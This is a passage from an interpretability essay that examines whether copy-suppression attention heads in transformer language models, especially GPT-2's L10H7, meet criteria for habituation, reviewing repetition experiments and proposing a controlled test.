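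In the three models tested immediately after the block, the word's probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off by about 20 copies. At the end of the new sentence, the probability usually rose and then fell as the number of copies increased. The table gives averages over about 200 nouns for five of the models.

| Model | Copies at the peak | Probability at the peak | Probability after 30 copies |
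|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 22.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 13.4% | 10.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 30 | 10.1% | 10.1% |

A rise followed by a fall fits the revised wording of the first hallmark, but it violates the stricter condition that Smart and colleagues use, which allows no increase from one stimulus to the next. The experiment did not measure recovery, which would have required withholding the word and then testing it again.

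The evidence for the fall is also weaker than the headline result suggests. For each noun, Wang took the highest probability at any count, subtracted the probability at 30 copies and divided by the highest. This number can't be negative, because 30 is one of the counts. Even curves that fluctuated without falling overall would produce a positive average, so a positive average in all 13 models is weak evidence of a fall. The average curves are better evidence, and 12 of the 13 peaked before 30 copies. In a follow-up with Spanish, Chinese, German and French, 30 of 42 did.

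The controls also don't show that extra copies of the target cause the later fall in its probability. Replacing the block with random words, with nothing or with 30 copies of "table" pushed the target's probability below 0.1% in the four models tested, which shows only that the target has to be in the prompt to become likely. A better comparison would put three copies of the target among 27 other words, to match the length of 30 copies. The fall does not seem to depend on a final sentence that invites a new word, since it persisted when that sentence called for the repeated word.

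Attention to the repeated block grew in all three next-token models that Wang examined. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it rose from about 0.11 of total attention with three copies to 0.47 with 30, although each copy received less. We would expect more attention and a lower probability if suppressing heads were responsible. But the measurement didn't separate heads that raise the word's logit from heads that lower it, and Wang doesn't claim a mechanism.

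There is similar tentative evidence from smaller models, tested over fewer repeats. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) examined 45 models trained on roughly the amount of language a child hears. More mentions of a word made the models more likely, on average, to predict it. After five passes through the training text, a second or third mention strengthened this effect in 96% to 100% of cases. After 20 passes, the figure was only 60% to 80%. The better-trained models therefore respond less consistently to additional mentions, but their overall response still grows.

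Neither study measured a copy-suppression head. The opposing heads that Mahaut and Franzon found in loops grew stronger with each cycle, but those heads may not lower the repeated token's logit.

### Recovery without a fading memory

Smart and colleagues point out that transformers lack a built-in fading memory. Attention finds earlier tokens by their content, so a token's influence needn't weaken with distance. A particular head could still learn to favour recent tokens, so recovery has to be measured rather than inferred from the architecture.

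The signal that triggers suppression can come from far back in the text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) studied 16 heads that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In two sets of measurements, the median distance to the selected occurrence was 72 and 127 tokens, and a tenth of the distances exceeded about 700 and 870 tokens, respectively. A suppressing head may therefore have copying to counteract long after a word last appeared. The near-perfect predictions that Vaidya and colleagues saw when GPT-2 reread a passage also suggest that copying can reach far back.

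There are two ways a transformer could seem to recover without any memory fading:

- A word eventually leaves the context, which in GPT-2 holds 1,024 tokens. Its effect then disappears all at once. This could technically satisfy the recovery condition, but only as a film of limited length "forgets" whatever the camera recorded over.
- New text competes for attention. In the toy example, if the rest of the text came to attract twice as much attention, the share on " love" would fall from 0.6 to 0.43 and the subtraction from 1.8 to 1.3, even if its own attention score hadn't changed.

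The second effect could make suppression weaken gradually with distance. A test must keep text length constant to distinguish this effect from a preference for recent words.

### A check on responding

Unlike a habituating pathway, L10H7 is triggered by a prediction that a word will come next. In the names task, its attention to "Mary" rises and falls with the name movers' signal even when the sentence stays the same. The word must also appear earlier in the text for the head to suppress the prediction.

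The head therefore restrains a tendency to respond. It is more like a speaker who avoids using the same word twice than a sleeper who no longer notices the clock. Repeating the word and still hearing the clock would have different causes.

Repetition matters indirectly, because earlier heads often predict a word only after it has appeared. L8H9, the head that *Copying Before Suppression* followed through training in Pythia-160M, may come closer to habituation, because it attends mostly to the second mention of a repeated name. Nobody has tested whether a third mention would increase the head's effect.

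### Does the comparison with Sokolov help?

A defender of the analogy could reply that habituation also depends on prediction in theories like Sokolov's, so depending on prediction doesn't by itself disqualify L10H7.

The reply only partly works, because the effect is in the wrong direction. In Sokolov's theory, an animal habituates as it comes to predict a repeated stimulus better, so the stimulus becomes less surprising. L10H7 makes a repeated word more surprising by lowering its predicted probability. In the example where the head lowers the probability of " love" from 0.73 to 0.31, the loss if " love" does come next rises from 0.31 to 1.17.

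Induction heads fit Sokolov's theory better than copy suppression does, because they reduce the model's error on the second copy of a passage. If we treat that error as the response, it declines because induction heads copy from the first occurrence, and copy suppression counteracts this decline whenever the repeat continues.

The timing also differs. Sokolov's comparison takes place after a stimulus arrives, but L10H7 compares the current prediction with earlier tokens before the next token is available, so it cannot check whether the prediction was right.

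The biological side of the comparison is also unsettled. *Dissociable dynamic effects of expectation during statistical learning* reports criticism that studies of expectation in vision often confuse expectation with repetition, surprise, attention or novelty.

Results for words are mixed. Song and colleagues found an effect of expectation that began more than 300 milliseconds after a word appeared, but they found no effect in a later study. *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability* reviews work on the N400, an electrical brain response to words that shrinks when a word repeats. The N400 also shrinks somewhat when readers see a word that an earlier sentence led them to expect but did not contain.

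That last result, that expectation alone can produce a partial repetition effect in readers, is the best biological evidence for a link between prediction and something like repetition. L10H7 can't reproduce the effect because it needs both a prediction and an earlier occurrence of the predicted word to attend to.

### An informal test of falling activity

One self-published experiment looked for habituation inside a transformer. A forum automatically rejected the write-up under a rule against text produced with heavy AI assistance. Nobody appears to have checked the measurements independently, though the rejection doesn't show that they are wrong.

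The experiment tested Qwen3-4B on three prompts. The first repeated the sentence "The dog barks every night" 20 times in a row, the second put unrelated sentences between the repeats, and the third alternated the original sentence with paraphrases. At each "dog", the experiment measured the size of the output vector from the multilayer perceptron in six layers. The table shows the reported change in size over each prompt, with an asterisk where there was no significant trend.

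| Layer | Identical sentences | Unrelated sentences between | Paraphrases between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −42.6% | −34.2% | −24.9% |
| 10 | −42.6% | −2.8%* | −22.5% |
| 20 | −16.4% | +12.9%* | −9.1% |
| 30 | −35.3% | −34.2% | −0.2%* |
| 34 | +9.9%* | +7.6%* | +36.5%* |
| 35 | +44.7% | +77.7% | +29.3%* |

The write-up interprets the falls as habituation and the rise in the last layer as preparation for the output. The design can't support that interpretation because every later "dog" also has more text before it, so repetition and position change together. The experiment needed a control in which "dog" first appeared after an equally long passage without repeats. The prompt with unrelated sentences helps a little, but it isn't such a control because "dog" still recurs throughout it.

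The size of a vector is also a poor measure of a response to "dog" because it doesn't show whether the perceptron is making "dog" more likely, making it less likely or doing something else. Activity can also change with repetition for unrelated reasons. In Llama 2, Yona and colleagues traced one such change to the mechanism that detects the start of a text, rather than to filtering of familiar input.

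The experiment also had no recovery test, and all its prompts used the same word in one model. It has no direct bearing on copy suppression because it measured perceptrons and no attention heads. Wang's study is much stronger in the number of words and models it tested, despite the problems with its main statistic.

### An experiment that would decide

A decisive test would vary how often a word has appeared while holding constant how strongly the model predicts it. GPT-2 Small is the best place to start because its suppressing heads are strong and already identified. Larger models would be a poor first choice because Gupta and colleagues measured little standing suppression in Pythia-12B.

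The experiment could work like this:

1. Write passages of equal length, with the test position always at the 400th token. Include the target word once, twice, four times or eight times, and fill the other places with different words of the same kind.
2. For each count, vary the spacing between occurrences and the gap between the last one and the test position, from about 20 tokens to 250.
3. Put an unexpected token, such as a word from another language, shortly before the test position in half of the passages. Put an ordinary word there in the other half.
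4. Just before L10H7 computes its query, set the part of its input along the target's unembedding direction to the same value in every passage. Record the head's attention scores and how far it lowers the target's logit.
5. Run the passages again with the head's entire query copied from one reference passage.

The last two steps separate two routes by which repetition could affect the head. Much of L10H7's query remains unexplained, and some of it might carry information that a word has occurred several times. The fifth step removes that information, which is still present in the fourth. If suppression grew with the number of occurrences only in the fourth step, the information would be reaching the head through its query.

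With the prediction fixed, habituation and a constant strength of suppression lead to different expectations:

| Change to the passage | If the response habituates | If the strength of suppression is constant |
|---|---|---|
| More occurrences | More suppression, up to a limit | No change |
| Occurrences closer together | More suppression | No change |
| Longer gap before the test | Less suppression | No change |
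| Unexpected token before the test | Less suppression | No change |

A head that passed the first and third tests would meet both conditions Smart and colleagues consider necessary. If suppression grew with the number of repetitions but didn't shrink over a longer gap, the head would be sensitive to repetition without habituating. The test with the unexpected token checks for dishabituation, which isn't a necessary condition.

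Attention scores are needed because several copies of a word attract more total attention than one, which can increase suppression even if each copy's score stays the same. That increase would count as habituation in the pattern of responses, but the mechanism would only be the head adding up matches. A change in each copy's score would be better evidence that the head responds to repetition itself. The scores would also show whether an unexpected token had merely drawn attention to itself.

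A further test could borrow the design that Summerfield and colleagues used with faces, which compares blocks where repeats are common with blocks where they are rare. *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry* describes a version in which no picture appears in more than one pair. A text version could use lists of word pairs, with mostly repeated words ("lamp lamp") in some lists and mostly different words ("lamp river") in others. L10H7 should suppress repeats more in the lists where they are common, because earlier layers should predict them more strongly there. If holding the prediction fixed removed this difference, that would confirm that the head's suppression depends on the prediction.

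None of this would show what the head is for. Training for accurate probabilities could also teach a head to suppress a word more after several repeats, if copying is less reliable then, or less after a long gap, if copying is more reliable then.

### Why this wouldn't amount to boredom

Even a head that met every criterion for habituation would be a poor basis for boredom. Boredom, in the ordinary sense, lasts through an activity and inclines someone to leave it for another. L10H7 lowers the scores of particular words at one position, then repeats the computation at the next. If an earlier "Adobe" is still in the context, the head suppresses the second "Adobe" in a sentence about passwords, whether that sentence is on the first line or the fiftieth page.

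The simple robot in *Novelty Detection for Robot Neotaxis* (2000) comes closer in one respect, though its mechanism is still far from boredom. It has a stored value that falls while a stimulus continues and recovers after it stops. This kind of lasting state can influence a robot's choice of activity, for example by helping to steer it towards what is new (neotaxis).

Copy suppression can change the next word, and a different word can change the text that follows, but no known quantity in L10H7 builds up over a long task and makes the model more likely to abandon it. To look for such a state, researchers would have to track a model's internal activity and its choices over whole tasks, including tasks in which the wording never repeats.
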